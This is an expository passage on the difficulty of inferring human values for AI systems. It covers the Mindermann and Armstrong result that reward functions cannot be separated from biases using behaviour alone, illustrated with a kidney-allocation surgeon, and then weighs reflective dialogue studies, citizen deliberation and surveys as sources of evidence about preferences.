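Varying every feature would still leave a deeper ambiguity, which Mindermann and Armstrong analyse mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome or action, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

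Suppose a surgeon always gives the kidney to the younger of two patients. Each row below explains her behaviour perfectly.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To favour younger patients | She does what she wants |
| To favour older patients | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does in every situation | She does what she wants |

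Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner reconciles the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour, like the surgeon's habit. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI system that tries to serve the surgeon also can't limit the damage by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

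When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation of the surgeon has to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanation by habit adds almost nothing to that minimum. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it has to distinguish what she cares about from where she goes wrong. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few more symbols, so the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she does is nearly as simple as the sensible one.

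This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the result should hold in any reasonable language, but researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

Choice experiments avoid the problem by assuming a planner, a rule for how people turn preferences into choices. The logit model assumes that people tend to choose the more attractive option, and predicts that 60% will choose patient A in the running example. A second version reverses both weights, so that extra years and children make a patient less attractive, and assumes that people tend to choose the less attractive option. It also predicts 60%, and no answer to any question about the two patients could distinguish the two versions.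 Researchers choose the first because they assume that people are roughly competent at getting what they want, which Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption.

A few modest assumptions rule out implausible interpretations, such as that surgeons always do the opposite of what they want. The ambiguity matters more where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Someone who would rescue one identified child instead of preventing ten anonymous deaths may be misjudging the numbers, or may think that people have special duties to those whose need they can see. An AI system will correct this choice if it treats it as a bias and copy it if it treats it as a value.

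Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Under this assumption, failing to compare every detail of two patients looks like a reasonable shortcut, and the surgeon who always defeats her own aims looks very unlikely. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. But Boerstler and colleagues found that on one controversial kidney question, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Longer thought may therefore sometimes be a sign of confusion rather than careful judgment.

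Stated judgments provide information that choices don't. The surgeon can say that she misjudged the older patient's prospects, that she was tired, or that she would decide the same way again. Other surgeons can comment on her decision too. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share some normative assumptions. A system that learned these assumptions could use them to interpret choices, and researchers could ask survey respondents which past choices they regard as mistakes.

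But speech is also behaviour, so if the surgeon always did the opposite of what she wanted, she might also say the opposite of what she believed. To learn anything from her words, the observer has to assume that people are mostly sincere and have some insight into their own motives. That is more plausible than assuming they choose well under pressure, but people do invent flattering reasons for what they have done. And even if the surgeon sincerely says she values youth for its own sake, the observer learns what she wants but not whether a hospital should act on it.

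### Reflection before answering

If quick answers mix values with prejudices and mistakes, asking people to think first might help. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested such a system with 30 participants. Each participant comments on several examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then infers which features the participant may be relying on and suggests others to consider, and the participant responds. Finally, the participant comments on an example for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The model uses the whole conversation to predict how that participant would judge new cases.

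In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid world was behaving respectfully. Their definitions of respectful behavior varied widely. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. The system's predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue and 50% for guessing. In the second study, nine participants judged dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. Because there were so few participants, the second gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 27 percentage points.

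A simple neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own answers did worse than the dialogue on respect (59%) but better on the driving dilemmas (79%). Pooling everyone's answers gave 48% on respect and 77% on the dilemmas. Conversation therefore seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word and the researcher can collect only a few answers from each person.

The studies don't show that reflection brings people closer to their real values. Participants finished the dialogue before giving the answers used to measure accuracy, and several had revised their idea of respect because of features the system suggested. If the conversation changed what people thought, a model that had read it would predict their later answers better. Such a change could be progress, since people often work out their views by considering new examples, or it could mean that the language model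 had influenced them. Blair and colleagues drew all their participants from one university, so other people might respond differently to the suggestions.

A researcher could test this by having several systems suggest different features to randomly chosen groups, then questioning everyone again a month later. If the groups moved towards similar views and kept them, reflection probably helped them think. If each group adopted whatever its own system had suggested, the researcher would have measured the effect of the suggestions.

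### Deliberation among citizens

People can also reflect together. A hospital could invite a random sample of citizens to hear from surgeons and patients, discuss the priorities in small groups, and then answer the survey again. The surgeons could correct mistakes about how drinking affects a transplant. Anyone who thought old people were a burden would have to defend that view to a 70-year-old on dialysis. Participants would also give reasons, which the hospital could apply to new cases. Deliberation would therefore strengthen the case for treating the answers as values, giving them authority, and extending them to new situations.

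The German commission also deliberated, holding five plenary meetings, questioning outside experts and taking test drives in automated cars. But its members were specialists and officials, and citizens might have weighed age against equality differently. Li describes research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed different rules for AI than developers did. She also warns that communities need time, money and organisation to take part, so deliberation could favour the groups that already have them.

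Discussion also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 100 people talk in ten groups of ten, and members of the same group end up giving somewhat similar answers, with a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 100/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53. Confident speakers can sway a group, and the organisers influence everybody through their choice of experts. A hospital could reduce these problems by running separate panels with different organisers and checking whether they reach similar conclusions.

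### Surveys as evidence

Designers can also consult a survey without being bound by it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the preferences researchers collect as information about what people care about, to be considered alongside other information. On this view, a kidney committee would write the rule and give its reasons, then compare the rule with the public's answers. If the committee ranked patients purely by waiting time and 80% of respondents favoured patients who would gain much more from a transplant, it would have to reconsider the rule or explain why it kept it. It might well have a good reason, such as patients' need for a rule they can predict.

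Using the survey as a check on designers requires much weaker assumptions. The committee doesn't have to assume that the public is right, or that the weights apply to patients nobody described. It only needs answers that are stable and representative enough to show that many people object. The Moral Machine could serve a similar purpose for Germany's rules. The preference for the young suggests that the government would have to explain the ban on using age to people who find it surprising, but it is no reason to lift the ban.

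Surveys can also reveal disagreement that an average hides. If one group of respondents would give a patient the kidney 95% of the time and another only 10% of the time, the algorithm could pass the case to a committee instead of averaging the two rates. Similarly, chatbot developers could look for requests on which people disagree sharply and have the chatbot set out the competing views.

The weakness of this approach is that designers can ignore evidence they don't like. A committee could cite the public's values when a survey agrees with its rule, and blame prejudice or careless answers when it doesn't. The hospital could make this harder by publishing, before the survey, which results would lead it to change the rule and which kinds of preference it will disregard.
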